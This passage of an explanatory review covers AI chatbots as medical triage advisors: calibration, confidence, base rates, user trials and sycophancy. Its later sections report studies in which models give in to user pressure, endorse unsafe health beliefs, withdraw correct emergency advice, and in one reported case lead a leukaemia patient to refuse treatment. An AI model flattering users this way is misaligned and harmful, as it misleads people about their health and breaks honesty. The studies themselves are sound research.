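A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. The Brier score measures the overall error of a set of forecasts. For each case, p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Averaging the squared differences over N cases gives:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

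Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The next table has invented forecasts for 1,000 dizzy users, 25 of whom have an emergency.

| Warning signs | People | Emergencies | Actual rate | Calibrated model | Model that overstates small risks | Model that understates small risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 800 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 3% | 0.1% |
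| Some | 150 | 3 | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Many | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three models rank the users in the same order, so they would score the same on a test of ranking. But sending everyone with a predicted probability above 1% to hospital gives very different results for each model. Net benefit is again 99 units for each emergency caught, minus 1 for each false alarm.

| Model | Sent to hospital | Emergencies caught | Net benefit in units | Brier score |
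|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 200 | 23 | 2,100 | 0.0169 |
| Overstates small risks | 1,000 | 25 | 1,500 | 0.0181 |
| Understates small risks | 50 | 20 | 1,950 | 0.0170 |

The Brier scores are nearly identical because squaring a small error makes it tiny. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model can make decisions near a 1% threshold.

Calibration isn't enough by itself either. A model that gave each of these 1,000 people a 2.5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell them apart. In their test on CARE-BENCH, You and colleagues included a similar forecast, which ignored the patient and always used each of the four actions' usual frequency as its probability. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 1 percentage point, compared with 13 to 32 points for the five AI models.

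In the same test, the model with the best probabilities wasn't the best at choosing. GPT Sol chose the right action in 60% of cases and Jev in only 53%, but Jev had the slightly better Brier score, 0.610 against 0.632. (With four actions to add up, equal probabilities would score 0.75.)

### Disease probability, confidence and agreement

A model might estimate a 2% chance that a dizzy user is having a stroke and also be 95% confident that going to hospital is the right advice. These are consistent because 2% is above the threshold for going. If the user asks ten times and the model always answers "hospital", the agreement among its answers is 100%. The threshold formulas should use the 2%, not the model's confidence in its advice or the agreement among its answers.

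Models' stated confidence is often crude. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models mostly state a confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5. A model that rounded disease probabilities the same way couldn't distinguish 1% from 3%.

A model's confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence more accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found too much confidence on hard questions and too little on the easiest ones, so confidence gives the least warning of a possible error on hard questions, where an advisor most needs it.

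Agreement among repeated answers is a somewhat better guide. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites a study of open-ended clinical questions in which agreement separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, scoring between 0.68 and 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But agreement can't reveal an error the model makes every time. In the asthma case, for example, ChatGPT Health's answers agreed almost completely and were nearly all wrong by the physicians' standard.

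Chatbots usually express probabilities in words rather than numbers, which adds another source of error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to expressions of likelihood. If a chatbot uses "unlikely" for a 20% risk and the user takes it to mean 10%, the wording alone can falsely reassure the user.

### ELICITED

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, tested whether a model's stated confidence falls when it makes a dangerous triage error. They built conversations from the records of 4,041 emergency-department visits in three steps:

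1. They sorted each record by who could know what at the start of triage. The clinician could see facts such as age, pulse and earlier diagnoses, while the patient knew the complaint, the level of pain and the medicines taken at home. Everything that happened later stayed hidden.
2. One language model played the clinician and asked questions. Another played the patient and could reveal only the patient's facts.
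3. A checking step linked each fact the patient revealed to an entry in the record, to keep out invented symptoms.

Eleven models then read finished conversations from 1,013 of the visits and scored each of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent. The level in the hospital record counted as correct. The table shows ranking scores for five of the models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

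| Model | Ranking score | Visits under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.763 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.711 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.671 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.630 | 33.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.559 | 62.1% |

Claude Fable 5 was the best at ranking but under-triaged more visits than GPT-5.6 or the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. When the models asked the questions themselves, GLM-4.7-Flash drew out the most facts, 68% of those the patient could report, but it also under-triaged the most visits.

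These rates would probably be lower in an ordinary emergency department. Zhu and colleagues chose urgent cases, and 48% of the visits were at the two most urgent levels, so there were many chances to under-triage. The recorded levels can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million visits in which 3% of the recorded levels were not urgent enough and 29% were too urgent. Some of the "under-triage" may therefore be a model correcting an overcautious nurse's rating.

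An error counted as severe if the model chose level 4 or 5 for a visit recorded as level 1 or 2. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on average when they made severe errors than when they were right. Most of the other models with enough severe errors to compare were at least as confident when they made those errors as when they were right. A company using one of those models couldn't catch the model's worst mistakes by sending low-confidence cases to a nurse. With GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, it would catch only some of them, because a lower average doesn't mean lower confidence on every severe error.

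*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on 78 vignettes from the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 82%, and it was right 85% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small open model, had an average confidence of 81% but was right only 50% of the time, so a user who saw only the confidence couldn't have known which model was more accurate.

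Confidence can still help sort easier questions. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Jev was at least 90% confident in three quarters of its answers to specialist exam questions, and 98.5% of those answers were right. But on realistic diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Sol was more accurate than Jev and the other models of its type, and none of them had a practical advantage in calibration.

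### Disease probabilities before and after a test

Few studies have asked language models for the probabilities needed to apply the thresholds. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five short cases that 553 US clinicians had already answered. They asked GPT-4 about each case 100 times and compared the estimates with ranges from published research. The table shows the median answers for two of the cases.

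| Case | Range from research | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, before a test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Breast cancer, after a negative test | Under 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Poor blood flow to the heart, before a test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Poor blood flow to the heart, after a positive test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Poor blood flow to the heart, after a negative test | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% |

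GPT-4's estimates were within the range in two of the six rows, and the clinicians' were in none. GPT-4's first estimate for breast cancer was off by less than one percentage point but at least three times too high, which is a large error for an advisor working near a 1% threshold.

GPT-4 did worse than the clinicians on a case whose wording suggested a urinary infection. The patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, so the chance of an infection was at most 1% before the test. GPT-4's median estimate was 26%, and it rose to 90% after a positive result, when the research supports at most 8%. Some clinicians were not misled by the wording. Chatbot users often name the illness they suspect, which may cause the same error.

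A year later, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues repeated the cases with OpenAI's o1-preview (*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, 2024). It did about as well as GPT-4, except on the heart test, where it came closer to the research.

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, on the records of 660 hospital patients whose diagnoses physicians had confirmed by chart review. The models were asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. On average, their stated percentages separated ill patients from others no better than guessing. When the researchers instead read the probabilities the models gave to the answers "yes" and "no", every estimate was between 32% and 34%, although the true rates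 for the three conditions ranged from 11% to 43%. A conventional statistical model trained on the same kind of records did much better.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven open models revise an estimate as evidence arrives. It showed them a series of coin flips and asked how likely heads was on the next one. Someone who starts with no view about the coin should answer (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), which is 70% after six heads in eight flips. The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. In a triage task, the models also tended to push cases of middling urgency towards the extremes. The models belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are well behind current ones.

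*MoBayes* (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, was still much less accurate on the rarest third of 49 diseases, and attributes this to the model favouring diseases that appear often in medical text. The paper's alternative uses a language model only for the conversation and a separate program to calculate the probabilities. Its accuracy hardly changed between common and rare diseases. The test measured whether the top diagnosis was right, so it doesn't show whether diseases that either system rates at 1% are present in about 1 in 100 cases.

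Doctors also decide without good probabilities. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, only 23% of clinicians' estimates were close to those of a validated prediction rule, and 56% were too high. After the clinicians received the rule's probability and a home test result, about half changed their decision, and the share who wanted the patient to come in fell from 41% to 20%. A chatbot's probabilities could therefore be inaccurate and still improve on current practice, though in many cases the best comparison would be a simple prediction rule.

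### Where the correct answer comes from

Most triage benchmarks take the right answer from a panel of experts or from guidelines. A model calibrated on such a benchmark can predict how often the experts would agree with its advice, but this isn't the chance that the patient is ill. Experts also disagree with each other. You et al. excluded 29 of 482 HealthBench conversations because the physicians had no single majority answer.

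Only later outcomes can show whether a 1% estimate is right, but they can also mislead. Prompt treatment may prevent the event the model predicted, and an undiagnosed illness looks like good health. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) adds that when a disease is rare, a few mistakes in the reference answers can badly distort a model's measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have an emergency, and the reference answers identify all of them but also wrongly label 1% of the other users as having one. A model that finds only the 100 real emergencies would then appear to miss about half of the 199 labeled ones.

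Low probabilities also take a lot of data to check. If a model gives 1,000 people a 1% chance of an emergency and is exactly right, usually between 4 and 16 of them will have one. Measuring the rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 10,000 such people. Most triage benchmarks are far smaller.

### Base rates among chatbot users

Even a model that is perfectly calibrated in a clinic may be wrong for people who write to a chatbot, because serious disease may be rarer among them. An advisor can correct for this if it knows how common the disease is in both groups. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

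corrected odds = model's odds × (odds among chatbot users / odds among clinic patients)

Suppose a model gives a user a 10% chance of having a disease, which would be right in a clinic where 5% of patients have it. If 1% of chatbot users with the same complaint have the disease, the corrected chance is 2.1%. If only 0.2% have it, the chance is 0.4%. With a 1% threshold for recommending more evidence, the model should recommend it in the first case but not in the second, and researchers who see only the conversations can't determine which rate is right.

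The correction also assumes that ill people describe the same symptoms in both settings. Chatbot users may write earlier, when an illness is still mild and harder to recognise. Some users turn to a chatbot only because they can't afford a doctor, and lowering everyone's probability would harm them most. A company could estimate the rates by contacting a random sample of consenting users a few weeks later and offering an examination to those who hadn't seen a doctor.

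### Rules and ranges instead of exact probabilities

An advisor doesn't always need an exact number. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) points out that doctors who use a scoring rule usually care about the category rather than the exact score. The HEART score for chest pain, for example, counts 0 to 3 as low risk, 4 to 6 as moderate and 7 or more as high. Treating a missing fact as normal, as ALLMTS does, can put someone in too low a category.

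The alternative is to calculate the highest and lowest scores that the missing facts allow. *Grading the Graders* (2026) does this for fictional patients with suspected appendicitis. One patient lacked a blood result, but the score had to be between 7 and 9. Every score in that range is high risk, so the decision didn't depend on the missing result. Another patient's score could be anything from 3 to 8, so the advisor would need more facts.

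The same method works with probabilities. Suppose the dizzy user's chance of an emergency is between 0.5% and 3%, and the advisor asks about weakness on one side, the question with 80% sensitivity and specificity. After a yes, the chance is between 2% and 11%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the user should go to hospital. After a no, it is between 0.1% and 0.8%, which is below the threshold. Either answer settles the decision, even though the highest starting estimate is six times the lowest.

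A rough figure is also enough when it is far from any threshold. The tired 40-year-old's chance of a serious physical disease is about 4%. With the invented values used earlier, the blood test is worthwhile at any chance between 1.2% and 28.6%, so the advice would be the same if the true figure were 2% or 10%.

A probability range doesn't settle the decision if it still includes the threshold after the advisor has asked every useful question. The advisor then has to weigh the harm of each possible error. Clinical rules also have limits, because many vague complaints have no validated rule and most rules come from studies of clinic patients. A "low risk" category may also be above the advisor's threshold. If 2% of the people in that category are having a heart attack, an advisor with a 1% threshold should still send everyone in it to hospital.

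## Do people act on the advice?

An advisor can estimate the probabilities well, choose the right action and still fail if the user misreads or ignores the advice. All four views depend on what the user does next. A test is pointless if the user will ignore its result, and waiting is safe only for someone who seeks help when the wait is over. If people stay at home when told to go to hospital, the advice does little harm to those who are healthy, but it also does little good for those who are sick. Asking questions helps only if the user answers them clearly.

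In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the net benefit was about 6,300 units when laypeople decided alone and 7,400 when everyone followed a cautious advisor. If half the users follow the advisor and the rest decide for themselves, the net benefit is 6,850, so the advisor adds 550 units instead of 1,100. The symptom checkers of 2020 did worse than laypeople, so users would have done better by ignoring their advice.

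### A trial with 1,298 people

The best evidence on how people use a chatbot's advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold, anaemia, gallstones and bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that someone in each scenario should consider.

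The 1,298 UK participants each worked through up to two scenarios as if they were ill at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

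| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Controls | Somewhat under 50% | About 43% |

The figures in the controls' row are approximate. The conditions figure comes from the odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times as high for controls as for people using a model. The dispositions figure is the overall average, since the groups didn't differ significantly.

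The chatbots made people worse at working out what might be wrong but made no measurable difference to what they decided to do. The decision matters more to someone asking whether to worry. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, so there was no sign that the chatbots pushed people towards unnecessarily urgent care.

Following the models' advice more closely would have helped only to a limited extent. When tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right level of care in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Someone who always copied Llama 3's answer would have done only slightly better than the control group. The scoring also accepted only one level of care as correct, which can count reasonable advice as wrong.

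### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with users. Fewer than 34.5% of the users' final answers included one. Most of the drop therefore came after the model had named a relevant condition.

This is partly because the chatbots offered several possibilities and left users to choose. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's list at random.

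Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user left important facts out of the first message, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the chatbot towards one explanation.

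The chatbots also made mistakes. One advised a person in the UK to call a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In the scenario about bleeding around the brain, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that user to get emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Asking the second user how the headache began might have led it to recommend emergency care, though the symptoms both users had reported already called for urgent help.

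People may also describe their symptoms less well to a machine. Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write simulated symptom reports for either a chatbot or a physician, and found that the reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency (*Nature Health*, 2026). According to SciTechDaily, the researchers recommend showing users an example of a good description and asking follow-up questions when something is missing.

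### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024 and are several generations old. KlinikeBench showed that newer models are much better at interviewing when that is their task, so they would probably lose less information at the start of the conversation. Users could still pick the wrong item from a list at the end.

Tests with simulated patients can't establish whether people act on the advice. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, it chose the right disposition 57% of the time, well above the real users' rate. A scenario's difficulty for simulated patients was only weakly related to its difficulty for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

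A larger trial with somewhat newer models has finished, but its results don't appear to have been published. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registration from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. Veeva's listing of the same trial, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, describes a comparison of people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. The trial also compares both groups' answers with their own first guesses, which would show whether the advice improved their answers.

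### Trusting good and bad advice alike

Users would be safer if they could recognise poor advice and ignore it. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a study in *NEJM AI*, tested whether 300 participants could do this. They rated answers to medical questions written by either doctors on an online health platform or a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy.

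Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from a doctor. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice, including advice that could have harmed them or sent them to a doctor needlessly.

The difference in ratings between the two kinds of AI answer suggests that people can judge quality to some extent, but not well enough to protect them. An inaccurate answer that seems as good as a doctor's will reassure people just as easily. However, the participants were rating written answers, and someone in pain might be more careful or more eager to believe good news.

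In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although their own decisions were no better. Two users talked about the chatbot as if it were a person when explaining their choices. One of them said it "seemed pretty confident", though confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy.

People don't always act on advice they trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They found AI advisors more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. *Tailored to you* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. That experiment relied on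 what people said they had done, while the donation study measured what they did with money. People may also give more weight to advice about their health than to advice about their generosity, so the donation study is only weak evidence of how they respond to advice on other subjects.

### From plan to visit in Portugal

To find out whether advice changes the care people get, researchers have to follow them afterwards. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) did this with a symptom checker from Ada Health that CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, had built into its app. The symptom checker's report listed likely conditions with their probabilities and recommended a level of care.

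The study enrolled 1,470 adults between November 2023 and October 2024. Participants said what care they planned to seek, once before the assessment and again after reading the report. The app showed them links for booking care, such as a video consultation, only after they had answered the second time. The researchers checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed participants who had no recorded visit. They learned what 721 participants had done.

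The first two columns of figures cover the 1,338 people who gave a plan both times, and the last two cover the 717 whose first plan and later behaviour are both known.

| Type of care | Planned before the report | Planned after the report | Planned before the report | Actually did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home or pharmacist | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Primary care | 17.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 42.1% |
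| Specialist | 53.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 9.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Not sure | 12.6% | 5.0% | 13.0% | – |

A third of people changed their plan after reading the report, but many of the changes cancelled out. The big shift, from specialists to primary care, came later. Compared with their first plan, 29% of people ended up with less urgent care, 17% with more urgent care and 41% with the same, while the rest had been unsure. Even the plans people made after reading the report matched what they did only 45% of the time, so asking users what they intend to do doesn't tell us much about what they will do.

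The booking links may explain the shift better than the medical advice does. Someone who planned to see a specialist next month could tap a button and talk to a GP that day. The researchers didn't record which links people used, so they can't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the advice.

The paper's figures show that emergency visits rose, from 96 people who planned one to 152 who made one, although the discussion section reports a fall. Of the 96, 37 went somewhere less urgent instead, while 93 people who hadn't planned an emergency visit made one. Some of them may have followed the tool's advice, and others may have got worse.

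### How the doctors judged the care

Three senior CUF doctors who hadn't treated the patients decided what level of care each visit had needed. They didn't know what the tool had recommended, what the patient had planned or what happened afterwards. All three agreed in 89% of cases. Among people who didn't go to the emergency department, the share with appropriate care was 29.8% for their first plans. It rose only to 35.3% for the plans they made after reading the report, but to 64.4% for what they actually did.

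The doctors could presumably see from the visit notes where each patient had been treated, which might have made that choice look more reasonable. Much of the improvement probably comes from people seeing a GP instead of a specialist. That saves money and specialists' time, but choosing which doctor to see is a different decision from whether a worried person should seek care at all. The doctors couldn't judge the 50 people who stayed at home, because there were no visit notes for them.

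The panel judged emergency visits by separate criteria and considered 95 of 132 appropriate. More than half of those 95 were made by people who hadn't originally planned to go. The panel could also assess the visits of 29 people who had planned to go to the emergency department but went elsewhere, and 27 of them had been right to avoid it. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected broken wrist. The tool had correctly recommended emergency care to both, but they ignored the advice.

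There were few signs of harm. Of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, 5 needed emergency care between 3 and 11 days later, for problems such as worsening hepatitis. Among those who went directly to the emergency department, 13 of 132 had to return, but that group was probably more ill to begin with. Cotte and colleagues missed many hospital admissions, because CUF requires a large deposit and its patients often go to public hospitals instead.

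The study had no control group, so some people might have changed their minds without the app. Its participants were unusually keen to see a doctor, since they had to share their report with one to take part. Among the app's wider users, the share planning self-care rose from 13.7% to 16.9% after the report, which suggests that reassurance persuades some people. Germany's research ministry paid for the study with European Union money. Several of the researchers, including the one who ran the statistical analysis, work for Ada Health. Others work for CUF, whose statisticians audited the results.

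### Later visits, diagnoses and harm

None of this research links advice from general-purpose chatbots to users' later medical records, so it can't show how many heart attacks chatbots have caught, how many they have delayed treatment for, or how many needless appointments they have caused.

The four safety studies in the October 2026 review don't establish whether people act on advice from AI. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that all four tools followed fixed rules and none used machine learning. Only one study judged its tool by the care people went on to use, and it covered only COVID-19.

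Surveys give a rough picture of what people say they do. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that more than half of recent users turn to AI before or after seeing a doctor, which suggests that some use it to supplement care. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports from the same survey that 27% of recent users didn't want to pay for a visit and 14% couldn't. Advising these users to see a doctor doesn't remove the cost that led them to ask a chatbot.

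Workplace Insight's *People are using AI tools to self-diagnose* reports a survey in which 59% of AI users said they had delayed seeking help after digital reassurance, compared with 23% of non-users. AI users were also more likely to say they had sought unnecessary care (59% against 27%). If chatbots mainly reassured or mainly alarmed people, one gap should be much larger than the other. The gaps are similar, so chatbots may be causing both errors, or their users may just have more symptoms to make decisions about. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and people are poor judges of which of their own visits were unnecessary.

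The Portuguese study shows how to get better evidence. A chatbot company and a health system could use the same approach with consenting users, and randomly assign them to different versions of the advice to find out which version led ill people to get medical care sooner.

### Wording that people can act on

Until someone runs that trial, the best guide to wording is what went wrong in the studies above. Suppose a user in the UK writes that they have a terrible headache and a stiff neck, and that light hurts their eyes. A chatbot might answer:

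> This could be a migraine, a tension headache or, less commonly, something more serious such as meningitis. Resting in a dark room may help. You should seek medical attention if your symptoms are severe or don't improve.

The answer mentions the right kind of danger, so it would count as a success in a test of whether the chatbot named a relevant condition. But the user has to choose among three explanations, decide whether a terrible headache counts as severe, and work out what "medical attention" means. A more useful answer would be:

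> Call 999 for an ambulance now. A terrible headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis or bleeding around the brain, and it isn't safe to wait and see. Don't drive yourself, and ask someone to stay with you if you can.

This version opens with one clear next step, then gives the possible causes to explain why the step matters. The user doesn't have to pick the right cause. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment on moral advice in which people seldom adopted badly justified advice, so the reason is worth keeping even in a short answer.

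The advisor also has to say when to act. "Soon" could mean tonight to one person and next month to another. "By Friday" is better for a routine problem, because the user will notice when Friday has passed.

Finally, the user needs somewhere to go that is open, affordable and in the right country. At CUF, in-person primary care closes at one o'clock on Saturday and stays closed on Sunday. The panel considered 75% of weekday emergency visits appropriate but only 58% of weekend ones, perhaps because some people had few other places to go. "See your GP today" is poor advice on a Saturday evening unless the chatbot also suggests a video consultation or a phone line. For someone who can't pay, it should suggest a free or low-cost clinic instead of repeating that they need a doctor.

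If people follow clear advice more often and can't tell when it is wrong, clearer wording will make mistakes in the advice more harmful. At the rates in the Oxford trial, getting everyone to follow GPT-4o would have raised the share of right decisions from about 43% to 65%, while following Llama 3 would have raised it only to 49%. If a model were less accurate than its users, getting more of them to follow it would lower that share.

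A chatbot can reduce this risk by saying clearly what the user should do while admitting that the cause is uncertain, as in "You need to be seen today, although this may turn out to be nothing serious." It can also end by asking what the user is going to do. If someone with the headache replies that they'll lie down and see how it feels in the morning, the advice has failed, but the chatbot can still repeat it.

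## Users who ask to be reassured

Some users make it clear which answer they want. Someone who has found a lump may ask a chatbot to confirm that it's nothing, and argue when it suggests an appointment. An advisor should keep to its advice when a user argues like this. Other users have already had a good answer several times and come back because the relief wore off. In that case, the advisor may need to stop repeating the answer.

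### How training can produce agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or hopes, even when doing so conflicts with the facts or good judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, attribute it partly to how companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

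A slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose a chatbot soothes 20% of users who have a worrying lump and gives the rest correct advice, and that human graders choose the soothing answer 60% of the time. In the simplest version of the model, the odds in favour of the soothing answer grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each unit of training pressure, β:

odds after training = odds before training × 1.5^β

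At β = 5, the chatbot soothes 65% of these users. If the graders had preferred the correct answer by the same margin, it would soothe only 3%. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

Graders do seem to have this preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts and reinforced their negative emotions, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers had thought the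 model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. A company that relies on satisfaction ratings may miss false reassurance, because a user who hears that a lump is harmless is likely to be satisfied.

### Sycophancy in medical answers

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test in which researchers asked five models to explain why one drug was safer than another, when both names referred to the same drug, as with acetaminophen and Tylenol. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied in all 50 cases, although they could match the names correctly. When told that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs, each refused and explained the error in 47 of the 50. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still not use it.

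Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models and settings on 600 conversations in which a user holds an unsafe belief and pushes for agreement. A physician reviewed the correct position for every case.

| Message | What the user adds | Answers that supported the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | What friends and family think | 39.0% |
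| 4 | Articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | A demand for agreement | 75.7% |

The improvement at the third message is misleading, because 46.3% of those answers were too vague to classify as safe or unsafe. Models did worst when the user resisted seeking care for a symptom. GPT-5.4-Mini did best overall but still supported the unsafe belief at least once in half of its conversations. Most of the other models were small or open. Instructing the models not to be sycophantic lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 58% to 44%.

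*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five open models. After a correct first answer, the models switched to the user's false claim in 7.0% of trials. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five, did so 0.4% of the time, yet 35% of its answers in MedPRESS were unsafe.

The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. Ping and colleagues challenged the model once, on a medical fact. Joy and Farhan pushed four times, often about what the user personally could do without harm, and counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the belief, even with warnings. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers in Ping and colleagues' study, including its own, though its grades agreed well with those of human raters. Models probably change their advice under pressure more readily than they change factual claims. For example, a chatbot might never say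 that all lumps are harmless, but still agree that a user can wait until after the holidays to have one checked.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 450 cases in which someone asks on behalf of a child, an older parent or a pet. In some conversations the caregiver only asked follow-up questions, and in others they also said they preferred a worse option. When a model's initial answer was good, stating this preference made the model 10 to 51 percentage points more likely to give inappropriate advice within five replies, depending on the model.

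When the caregiver had this preference, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of such cases by its first reply, 42% by its second and 70% by its fifth. Without the preference, the rate by the fifth reply was 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave inappropriate advice in 34% of cases when the caregiver stated only a preference and in 65% when they also stressed practical obstacles. Changing only the caregiver's manner, for instance by adding distress, made much less difference. A conversation counted as failed after one bad reply, even if the model might have corrected itself in the next.

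People who play symptoms down put the same pressure on chatbots. In *SIM-UT*, health chatbots withdrew correct emergency advice. One agreed that a pregnant user's vaginal bleeding was not a problem because it had followed intercourse. Another agreed that a child with an ear infection, a new bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning. The simulated users had offered excuses, but no new symptom or test result that made an emergency less likely.

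### Agreement can also alarm

A user who fears the worst can lead a model towards an alarming answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, whose chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his doctor recommended would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died.

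Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's diagnosis their leading one 23% of the time. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 11% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis more often than that, in 42% of all such conversations, usually to a disease the patient hadn't mentioned.

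A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease changed the models' answers more often than most of the patients who named one. So if an anxious user keeps asking "are you sure?", the model may name a new disease for them to worry about.

### Why reassurance wears off

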